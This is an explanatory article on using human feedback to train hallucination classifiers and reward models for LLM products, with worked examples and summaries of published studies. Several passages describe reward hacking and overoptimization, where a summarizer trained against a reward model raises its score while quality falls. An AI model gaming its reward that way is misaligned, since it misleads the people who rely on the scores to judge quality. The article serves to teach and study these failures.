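# Data flywheels for language-model products: training hallucination classifiers and reward models on human feedback

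## What a data flywheel is and what it is made of

A data flywheel is a loop in which people judge a product's outputs, their judgments become data that improves the product, and people then judge the new outputs. The name comes from the heavy wheel in an engine, which takes effort to start and then keeps turning. Search engines have used clicks as judgments in this way for years. A product built on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, outputs summaries, answers or code. A judgment can be anything from a click on a thumbs-down icon to a sentence-by-sentence correction.

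In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part III)*, Yan, Bischof and four colleagues (2024), who build LLM products for a living, describe a version of the data flywheel that a small team could copy. People check the model's outputs and mark the defects. The team uses these marks to rewrite the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each request) or to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset), then repeats the process. In their example, a tool writes summaries, and an auditor labels each sentence for factual inconsistency, irrelevance or poor style. The inconsistency labels train a hallucination classifier, a model that estimates whether a statement lacks support, and the relevance labels train a reward model, which scores outputs.

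They write that such a loop "compounds over time". The passage is a few paragraphs of advice, with no experiment to support it. The claim about compounding needs evidence, because a loop that reuses its own outputs could just as easily compound mistakes.

Yan and colleagues also put the easier steps first. They call fine-tuning "heavy machinery" and report that most teams they knew that had rushed into it regretted it. They expect the model to be the least durable part of a product, since a better one will soon replace it. Labels and tests can still be useful after the model is replaced.

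### One summary, four datasets

Suppose a bicycle shop uses an LLM to summarize customers' letters for its repair staff. A customer writes that they bought a child's bicycle on 3 May and that the rear brake squeals. The shop adjusted the brake on 10 May, but the squeal came back, and the customer would like a new brake or a refund. The letter mentions in passing that the child rides to a school by the river. The model returns a five-sentence summary, and an annotator marks each sentence.

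| Sentence in the summary | Does the letter support it? | Does it bear on the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought a child's bicycle on 3 May. | Yes | Yes |
| The rear brake squeals. | Yes | Yes |
| The shop adjusted the brake on 10 May, but the noise returned. | Yes | Yes |
| The shop has promised a refund. | **No** | Yes |
| The child rides to a school by the river. | Yes | **No** |

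The refund sentence is very important to the staff, but it is false because the customer asked for a refund and nobody promised one. The school sentence is true but useless to a mechanic. A single grade for the whole summary, such as three out of five, would hide both problems. Labels that show which part is faulty, and how, are called fine-grained annotation.

The shop can turn this one marked-up summary into rows for four datasets.

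| Dataset | What the summary contributes |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Five rows, each with the letter, one sentence and a label: four "supported", one "unsupported" |
| Preference | One row with the letter and two summaries that differ only in the school sentence; the summary without it carries the label "chosen", the other "rejected" |
| Fine-tuning | One row with the letter as input and a corrected summary as the target: no school, and "The customer asks for a new brake or a refund" |
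| Test | The letter and its labels, on condition that the shop makes none of the rows above |

Both summaries in the preference row carry the corrected refund sentence, so the school is the only difference between them. If the shop paired the original summary with the fully corrected one, the two would also differ in the refund, and the label wouldn't show which difference decided the preference. The better summary is also the shorter one, and a few thousand pairs like this would teach a reward model to prefer short summaries. The shop therefore also needs pairs in which the worse summary is short because it leaves out something important.

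The data in the fine-tuning row costs the most because somebody has to write the correct text. The single-page edition of *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs*, a guide by Yan and colleagues, cites prices of $3.50 for a comparison and $25 for a written answer from Thomas Scialom, one of the researchers behind Meta's Llama 2 model. Yan and colleagues recommend yes-or-no labels and comparisons over rating scales because raters agree more often on them. Faulty examples are also scarce. In 2024, the guide put the baseline rate of factual inconsistency at 5 to 10%. If that is the share of summaries with a fault, an annotator has to read a thousand summaries to find 50 to 100 faulty ones.

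The letter can't go into the test set as well as the other three, because a model that has trained on the letter and its corrected summary may reproduce that summary from memory. A good result then wouldn't show how well the model handles the next letter. The shop also has to divide its data by letter, not by sentence. If the refund sentence went into training and the brake sentence into the test, both rows would contain the same letter, and the test would be easier than real use.

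Test sets also go out of date. In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) advise teams to keep their held-back data close to current use. If customers' messages are full of typos, for example, the test messages should be too. In a flywheel, this means setting aside some new letters in every round before anyone trains on them.

### The classifier and its threshold

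The hallucination classifier takes the letter and one sentence and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the letter does not support the sentence. Say the five sentences get 0.03, 0.02, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.10. The shop needs a threshold above which it treats a sentence as faulty. At 0.5, the classifier flags only the promised refund. At 0.3, it also flags the sentence about the adjustment, which is correct, and a mechanic wastes a minute checking it. At 0.9, it misses the false promise. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A shop that ends up honoring false promises will want a low threshold, while more misses are acceptable in a tool that sorts internal notes.

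Once the shop sets a threshold, it can hold back a flagged summary or have the model write a new one. It can also count flags to compare this month's prompt with last month's. The classifier doesn't have to be large. Yan and colleagues mention a 400-million-parameter model with an ROC-AUC of 0.84, meaning it ranks a random hallucination above a random faithful text 84% of the time.

However, this kind of filter checks only for factual consistency. It would pass "A customer wrote about a bicycle" at any sensible threshold, even though the summary is too vague for a mechanic to use. Yan and colleagues warn in the single-page edition that optimizing for factual consistency can make summaries vaguer and less relevant, which is a good reason to score relevance separately.

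### The reward model and its loss

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In the usual design it is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. It trains on preference pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another. Each item has a positive strength p, and

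P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the strength becomes e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small:

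loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the bicycle shop pair, suppose the summary without the school sentence scores 1.2 and the one with it scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the probability of the annotator's choice, σ(1), is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each pair pushes the score gap in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 when the order is correct and 0.73 when it is reversed. Pairs that the model already ranks well therefore change it little.

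The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The shop can't set a threshold on it as it does with the classifier's probability, at least until it has checked what scores good and bad summaries tend to get.

The loss also treats every recorded choice as correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth, because a labeler may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong. An annotator who hasn't opened the customer's letter might well choose the summary with the promised refund because it sounds definite. The reward model would then learn to give invented promises a higher score.

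### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the model that writes. For each of many letters, the summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where the KL divergence measures how far the summarizer's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a narrow range of summaries, mostly of the kind the starting model writes. Its scores are unreliable far outside that range, and maximizing them without a penalty will lead the summarizer to produce summaries that score too high for their quality.

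In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers trained summarizers at different strengths by varying the penalty. An overtrained model summarized a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later included profanity. Raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The related term overoptimization describes a training run in which, as Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the training score keeps going up while real quality eventually goes down.

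In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and used the other, like a held-out test set, to grade them. The two reward models agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the held-out one. However, both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers, so if those workers tended to prefer confident nonsense, both reward models would too, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

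Bai and colleagues also found that for much of the training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the KL divergence.

### From a pile of comparisons to weekly rounds

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project already had most of the parts of a data flywheel. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a summarization model to score well on the reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. They also preferred them to the summaries the original posters had written.

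Some of that success came from length, because labelers tended to like longer summaries and the models came to write summaries as long as allowed. After a correction for length, the preference rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained. OpenAI had a worse labeling problem in an earlier project. Labelers often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and this hurt the quality of the trained models. This time the company set up an onboarding process and a shared chat room for questions, and it tracked how often labelers and researchers agreed.

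Anthropic's 2022 project made collecting preferences routine. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant and at each step chose between two replies. Bai and colleagues gathered the data in three batches: one from their initial models, one from models that wrote several replies and kept the one an early reward model scored highest, and one from models already trained with RLHF. For the last batch, they updated both the reward models and the assistants roughly every week and sent the new assistants back to the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants clearly higher, and the advantage held in a controlled comparison with the size of the dataset fixed, so fresh labels on better outputs helped more than the same number of labels on old ones.

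*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains why a reward model needs new feedback as the language model improves. A reward model trained on an early model's outputs has learned mostly from mediocre answers, so its scores become unreliable for the better answers an improved model produces. New comparisons between good answers fix this, but the survey calls the procedure "expensive and time-consuming".

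Lambert writes that model-written text has since largely replaced human-written answers for teaching models to follow instructions. The shift is more mixed for preference data, and the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for the comparisons in these projects, but a company with a product can try to collect them from its users.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

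Users give explicit feedback when the product asks for it, for example by clicking a thumbs-up. They also give implicit feedback, which the company infers from their behavior. In Part II of their guide, Yan and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, where accepting a suggestion is a strong positive signal, accepting and then editing it is a weaker positive signal, and ignoring it is a negative one. They also describe an online marketplace where an LLM proposes a category for each new product and the seller can change it. Each change labels the LLM's category as wrong and the seller's as right, and the seller provides both labels just by listing the product.

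Explicit feedback depends heavily on how a product asks for it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked users for feedback. Those 32 almost always invited complaints, but invited praise much less often or in less detail. The most common format was a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of reasons or a text box. Most of the products examined gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback.

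The researchers then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, evaluate the feedback forms of a dozen products. Even though they work on AI features, these evaluators found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart as reasons for a complaint. This complicates the 2024 proposal, which needs those two labels kept separate. When 13 eBay users tested a prototype, they disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text on the screen or to the feature as a whole.

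The study had only thirteen users, all the evaluators were eBay staff, and eBay funded the work and employs two of the four researchers. The study also left out implicit feedback. Still, the confusion it found could easily arise at the bicycle shop. A mechanic's thumbs-down under the five-sentence summary could be about the false refund, the school by the river or the summarizing tool itself, and somebody would still have to open the letter and mark the sentences.

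## Training a hallucination classifier on annotated summaries

One marked-up summary gives the bicycle shop only one example of an unsupported sentence, but a classifier needs hundreds or thousands of examples. Eugene Yan, the first-named author of the 2024 guide, tried to get around this shortage in *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection*. Yan first trained a small model on summaries of a different kind of text, which other researchers had already annotated, and then trained it on the summaries of interest. The code dates from November 2023, going by *Visualizing Finetunes*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source software. The models are old, but a small team could still use the method.

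### From Wikipedia to the news

Yan started with a version of the language model BART that already had training in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and scores three possible relations between them: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which counts as neutral. The source article served as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. To get a single probability, Yan threw away the neutral score and compared the other two:

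P(inconsistent) = e^c / (e^c + e^s) = σ(c − s),

where c is the score for contradiction, s is the score for entailment and σ is the same sigmoid as in the reward model's formula.

Dropping the neutral score causes a problem when the source neither supports nor contradicts a claim. The letter to the bicycle shop asks for a refund but doesn't say whether anyone promised one, so an ordinary NLI model would probably label the promise neutral. Suppose its scores are 1 for contradiction, 3 for neutral and 0 for entailment. With all three scores, the probability of contradiction is 0.11. Without the neutral score, it rises to 0.73, but it would be 0.27 if the two remaining scores were swapped. The verdict now depends on two relations that were both unlikely according to the model's original scores. Fine-tuning has to teach the model to classify a claim as faulty even when the source merely doesn't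 mention it.

The target data came from the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB). Yan kept 500 of its news articles, each with one consistent and one inconsistent summary, and held back 100 articles for testing. The two kinds of summary are hard to tell apart. For example, one article reports that the Isle of Wight council changed how cars and pedestrians board a chain ferry after a resident complained. The inconsistent summary announces a new ferry service, but most of its words appear in the article.

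The borrowed data, from the Unified Summarization Benchmark (USB), consists of Wikipedia summary sentences before and after an editor corrected them. The earlier version is labeled "inconsistent" and the later one "consistent". Some labels are wrong because editors sometimes fixed only the grammar. In one pair, the sentence labeled inconsistent is just missing the word "the". Yan still trained on USB for three epochs (complete passes through the data), then on FIB for ten. A separate run used FIB alone.

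At a given threshold, precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of faulty summaries that it flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, since half the test summaries are faulty. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Yan reports at a threshold of 0.8.

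| Training after NLI | PR-AUC | Faulty summaries caught (of 100) | Sound summaries flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | Not reported | Not reported |
| News (FIB) only | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| Wikipedia (USB) only | 0.60 | 10 | 7 |
| Wikipedia, then news | 0.85 | 50 | 5 |

The model had barely improved after the Wikipedia stage, and a team that checked at that point might well have discarded the data. But the same ten epochs of training on news then worked far better than they had without the Wikipedia data. Yan hadn't expected this, and warns that the effect of blending in a dataset can be hard to measure directly.

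The experiment is small, though. The combined run also trained for thirteen epochs, compared with ten for the run on news data alone. Yan doesn't report a longer news-only run, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

*What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.84 for its small model. This is the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of sound texts that the classifier flags. It equals the share of pairs, each with one hallucination and one sound text, in which the hallucination scores higher. If two hallucinations score 0.81 and 0.30, and three sound sentences score 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. According to the guide, its model beat most LLMs of the time at less than 5% of their cost and latency.

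### RAGTruth: marking the faulty words

Yan's labels apply to whole summaries, whereas annotators for *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) marked the exact words that were hallucinated. *RAGTruth* covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and places them in the model's prompt. Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, completed the same 2,965 tasks, producing 17,790 responses. The tasks were to answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, describe restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarize news.

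The annotators used four labels: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict with the source, evident baseless information, and subtle baseless information. According to one source, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A response gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators labeled this an evident conflict. Subtle baseless information includes inferences and sentiments that the source doesn't state explicitly.

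Two annotators, paid $25 an hour, labeled each response in RAGTruth. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. A third reviewer checked the response when their labels differed considerably. RAGTruth counts a true fact that isn't in the source as a hallucination, but tags it so that other teams can choose not to count it. It also counts and tags cases where a model reads an empty field in a restaurant's data as "no".

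The annotators found hallucinations in 43% of all responses, and in about 14% of GPT-4's. Niu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a source and a response and write out the hallucinated spans, and compared it with a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the responses with hallucinations (recall), but only 47% of its flags were right (precision). The fine-tuned model caught 81%, and 77% of its flags were right. Its F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 78.7, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4-turbo. Both models did much worse at finding the exact hallucinated words, where the fine-tuned model's F1 was 52.7 and GPT-4-turbo's was 28.3.

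The fine-tuned model did worst on news summaries, where it missed 45% of the faulty ones. It was better at finding evident hallucinations than subtle ones.

### Trained detectors and LLM judges since 2025

In that comparison, GPT-4-turbo served as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. Judges have improved a lot since then, and on ordinary documents they now roughly match detectors trained for the task. The table shows one trained detector and one judge from each of four comparisons. The measures differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

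| Comparison | Measure | Trained detector | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues: RAGTruth | F1 | 78.7 (Llama-2-13B) | 63.4 (GPT-4-turbo) |
| Tamber and colleagues: four sets of summaries | Balanced accuracy | 73.5 (MiniCheck, 7B) | 77.4 (GPT-4o) |
| Chen and colleagues: answers from long documents | F1 | 66.3 (Mistral-7B) | 69.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Kovács and colleagues: answers from coding assistants | F1 on spans | 60 (Qwen3.5-2B) | 22 (Nemotron-3-Ultra) |

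The second row comes from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faulty texts and its accuracy on sound texts, so guessing gets 50%. MiniCheck was trained largely on errors that GPT-4 generated for the purpose. HHEM, a much smaller detector that the company Vectara trained partly on RAGTruth's human labels, averaged 67% at best.

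Other results favor small detectors. Yamada and Arase (2025) report that a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, outperformed a prompted GPT-4o. *HalluGuard* (2026) reports 77.1% for its own small detector and 75.9% for GPT-4o. A 1.2-point lead over a 2024 model isn't much evidence that a small detector would beat the models a company could use as judges today.

The third row uses TRIVIA+, a test with sources of up to 94,000 characters that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built at Amazon and describe in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). The judge led overall because of its results on long sources. On sources of more than 5,000 characters, the judge's F1 fell to 0.62 and the fine-tuned detector's fell to 0.50. The detector was slightly ahead on short sources, and it also led on RAGTruth's questions, by 0.67 to 0.62.

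The same fine-tuning method scored 0.996 on an older benchmark for which researchers had asked a chatbot to write wrong answers. It never scored above 0.68 on errors that models made unprompted, so errors written on purpose are evidently much easier to learn to detect.

This bears on the last row of the table, where the gap is widest. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, tested detectors on software fixes, with the request and the surrounding code as the source. The judges flagged correct new code as unsupported, presumably because it didn't appear in the source, and only about 13% of the text they marked was faulty. A fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 550 billion. However, a language model had created the errors in both the training and test data by making small changes to correct answers. The researchers reviewed every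 code example in the test set, so the labels there are good. But the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of errors made the same way, so its lead over the judges would probably be smaller on naturally occurring errors.

For ordinary documents, a team can start with an LLM judge and reserve its human labels for checking the judge. A trained detector is more attractive when the outputs are unusual or so numerous that running a large model on each one gets expensive.

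Human labels can also go into the judge's prompt. *FaithBench* (2024) collected annotated summaries by ten modern LLMs, choosing cases that were hard for detectors. Without examples, the best judge that Tamber and colleagues tried reached 68.8% balanced accuracy on it. When they gave the same model nine other annotated summaries of each article, it reached 84%. The bicycle shop couldn't copy this method exactly, because it summarizes each letter only once.

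The labels used to test a judge should also come from people. Chen and colleagues measured a judge's F1 as 0.93 against labels from another prompted LLM, but 0.69 against human labels.

### When hallucinations are rare

Half of Yan's test summaries were faulty, as were 43% of the RAGTruth responses and half of the code examples. Real products have far fewer faults. The 2024 guide gives a baseline of 5 to 10% and reports that LLM providers found it hard to get below 2%, even for simple summaries. At these lower rates, a classifier with the same error rates would raise false alarms in a larger share of its flags.

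Suppose 5% of the shop's summary sentences are hallucinated, and its classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 sentences:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, a precision of 30%. In general,

precision = recall × rate / (recall × rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − rate)),

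where the rate is the share of sentences that are hallucinated. If half of them were, the same classifier would have a precision of 89%. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal the problem, because recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one class and don't depend on how common hallucinations are. Yan's best model had a precision of 91% on the balanced test. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would drop to about 34% if 5% of summaries were faulty.

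The shop should decide what to do with a flag based on how much harm a false alarm would do. Blocking the summary is the most disruptive option. If each summary has five sentences and the flags fall independently, blocking every summary with at least one flag would withhold 52% of all summaries and 41% of those with no errors. Raising the threshold would block fewer summaries but miss more hallucinations. For example, if the classifier caught 50% of hallucinations and flagged 1% of sound sentences, 72% of its flags would be correct and the shop would block 16% of summaries.

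If the shop has the model regenerate each flagged sentence until a version passes, a false alarm wastes only a little computing time, since another sound sentence will usually replace the first. About 1.2% of the final sentences will be hallucinated, down from 5%. This assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, which is optimistic, because a letter that led the model to hallucinate once may well do so again.

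Niu and colleagues tested something close to regeneration by using their detector to choose between two models' responses on each of 450 tasks. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a randomly chosen response contained a hallucination 9.8% of the time. Accepting only responses in which the detector found no hallucinated spans reduced this to 4.8%, and just two tasks had no acceptable response. With two weaker models, the rate fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but 122 tasks were left without an answer. Regeneration works best for a model that is usually right. A team can also use the detector's score as a reward for training the model that writes the responses.

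A precision of 30% is acceptable for human review, because it cuts the reading needed to find one hallucination from about 20 sentences to three or four. But a reviewer who finds seven flags in ten to be wrong may start approving flagged sentences without checking them. The shop could regenerate every flagged sentence once and send a reviewer only those that get flagged again. If the attempts are independent, the reviewer would see about 18 sentences per 1,000 instead of 135. The shop could reserve outright blocking for promises of money, which do the most harm.

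### Why a detector ages

When a summarizer improves, its hallucination classifier can become less precise even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose a new model hallucinates in 1% of sentences instead of 5%, and the classifier, at the threshold chosen for the old model, still catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences. Of 1,000 sentences, it now flags 8 hallucinations and 99 sound sentences, so only 7.5% of the flags a reviewer sees are correct.

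*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024) ran a GPT-3.5-based detector on successive generations of LLMs and concluded that hallucinations get harder to detect as the models improve. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 80% on summaries by older, pre-ChatGPT models and 56% on those in *FaithBench*. GPT-4o's fell from 80% to 63% with the same prompt. Part of each drop comes from *FaithBench*'s choice of hard cases, so these figures don't isolate the effect of newer models. Tests also go out of date. Vectara, for example, replaced the documents behind its public hallucination leaderboard after newer models' scores had bunched together at the top.

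A product may also take on tasks that its detector wasn't trained for. LettuceDetect, a detector for ordinary RAG text, scored a span F1 of only 0.17 on the coding answers collected by Kovács and colleagues.

People disagree about borderline inferences. Chen and colleagues' 18 annotators had two rounds of training, after which each was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If better models mostly stop making blatant errors, a larger share of the remaining cases will be borderline.

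Hallucination labels can change greatly when the same examples are annotated again. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 examples from RAGTruth, the number of spans labelled as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865. The paper attributes the increase to omissions in the original labels, but a tenfold rise makes it likely that the new annotators also judged borderline cases more strictly. Measured against the new labels, 92% of the answers LettuceDetect flagged did contain hallucinations, but it caught only 23% of the answers that contained them.

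Yu and colleagues also relabeled the wider test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. An LLM flagged responses where its judgment differed from the old labels, and two of the researchers reviewed them. This was an efficient way to find missed cases, but it may have biased the new labels toward faults that LLMs can detect. The researchers' own detector, which is built from LLM prompts, performed best on the new labels.

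Relabeling a random sample of fresh outputs provides current estimates of the hallucination rate and the classifier's precision and recall, which help in choosing a sensible threshold. The sample has to include sentences that the classifier didn't flag, because any hallucinations it missed are among them. The sample also has to be large. If 5% of sentences are hallucinated, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 hallucinations, and a measured recall of 80% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. If only 1% are hallucinated, the sample contains about 10, and the margin grows to about 25 points. As a model improves and hallucinates less, more sentences therefore have to be labeled to measure the classifier's recall with the same precision.

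Training on fresh labels can also restore lost accuracy. Besides their best model, Kovács and colleagues trained a small detector of the same general type as LettuceDetect on their new examples. It reached a span F1 of 0.51 on code, compared with 0.17 for LettuceDetect, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data. Training labels don't have to be perfect. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 15% of theirs, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell only from 0.66 to about 0.63.

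More labels won't settle the borderline cases unless the annotators follow the same rule. For example, the shop has to decide whether a summary may call a customer annoyed when the customer writes that the squeal came back. It then has to write the decision down and apply it to both the old and new test sets. Otherwise, a stricter standard will make it look as if the summarizer has gotten worse.

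## Using factuality and relevance labels as rewards

So far the bicycle shop has used its hallucination classifier as a filter, which leaves the summarizer unchanged. If the shop uses the classifier's output as a reward instead, the summarizer learns to write sentences the classifier accepts. Many of these will be true, but training will also produce more of the false sentences that the classifier wrongly accepts.

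Yan and colleagues' 2024 guide proposed a reward model only for the relevance labels. By then, researchers had used both inconsistency and relevance labels as rewards in the same training run.

### Three kinds of error, three reward models

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) worked on questions that need answers of several sentences, based on passages supplied with each question. A small language model, T5-large, first learned the task from 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the remaining training questions. In one answer to each, paid workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that the passages didn't support, and missing information.

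The workers checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant. Under this rule, they would mark the sentence about the school by the river as irrelevant and not check whether it was true.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore had the factuality reward model score whole sentences and the relevance reward model score parts of sentences.

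| Reward model | Length of text scored | Score | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 | 70.9% (of pairs) |

The first two are ordinary classifiers, much like the shop's. The third trains on pairs of answers to the same question, using the pairwise loss described earlier, and learns to score the more complete answer higher.

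During reinforcement learning, each score arrives at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the segment it belongs to. The reward at token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t = T_kj] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log(P(a_t) / P_0(a_t)).

Here k runs over the reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. T_kj is the position of the last token in segment j, and the square bracket equals 1 if t is that position and 0 otherwise. R_k is reward model k's score for the segment, given the question x and the answer y, and w_k is that reward model's weight. The final term is a per-token version of the KL penalty, where P and P_0 are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the token a_t.

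Suppose the shop's summarizer writes three sentences and all the classifiers judge them correctly. The summary leaves out the failed repair, so the completeness model gives it −1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rear brake squeals. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.8 |
| The shop has promised a refund. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
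| The child rides to a school by the river. | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The total is 0.5. An ordinary reward model would give a single score after the last word, so the training algorithm would need many summaries to learn that the refund sentence lowers it. Segment-level rewards apply the penalty as soon as that sentence ends. The algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come after it, weighting nearer ones more heavily, so the false refund doesn't count against the sentence about the school.

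Oddly, these weights can reward a true but irrelevant sentence, depending on its punctuation. Leaving completeness aside, the school sentence earns 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, a net gain of 0.2. If it had a comma in the middle and both halves were irrelevant, it would lose 0.6 for irrelevance, a net loss of 0.1.

### Against a single preference score

For comparison, workers from the same group also chose between pairs of answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a single preference reward model on their choices. Detailed labeling and preference labeling each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer took about 15 minutes. Preference labeling took as long as detailed labeling because workers had to compare four long answers with one another.

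Workers then examined the trained models' answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on three rewards made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. Preference training had also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant or repetitive text.

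The difference in overall quality was less clear. Workers preferred the three-reward model's answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other answer on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The preference model was also a weak baseline. It predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%. This is some evidence that specific labels are easier to learn from, and the workers also agreed with each other more on those labels. But the experiment can't show how three rewards would compare with one good preference model.

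It also changed two things at once, since the new rewards separated the types of error and arrived more often. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of more frequent rewards alone by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text. They used the same toxicity classifier to score either the whole text once or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The toxicity score (the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts) was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. In this task, at least, more frequent rewards helped even though the classifier was the same.

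### What the weights change

Wu and colleagues next trained their question-answering model with three different weights on relevance, keeping the other two weights fixed.

| Relevance weight | Parts of sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Length compared with the 0.3 setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 100% |
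| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 111% |

These scores come from the reward models used in training, so they are a better measure of how the model responded to the weights than of the quality of its answers. The pattern still makes sense, because a model that copies background from the passages will be accurate and complete, but much of that background won't bear on the question. With a heavier penalty for irrelevance, it answers more directly, in its own words, and makes more factual mistakes.

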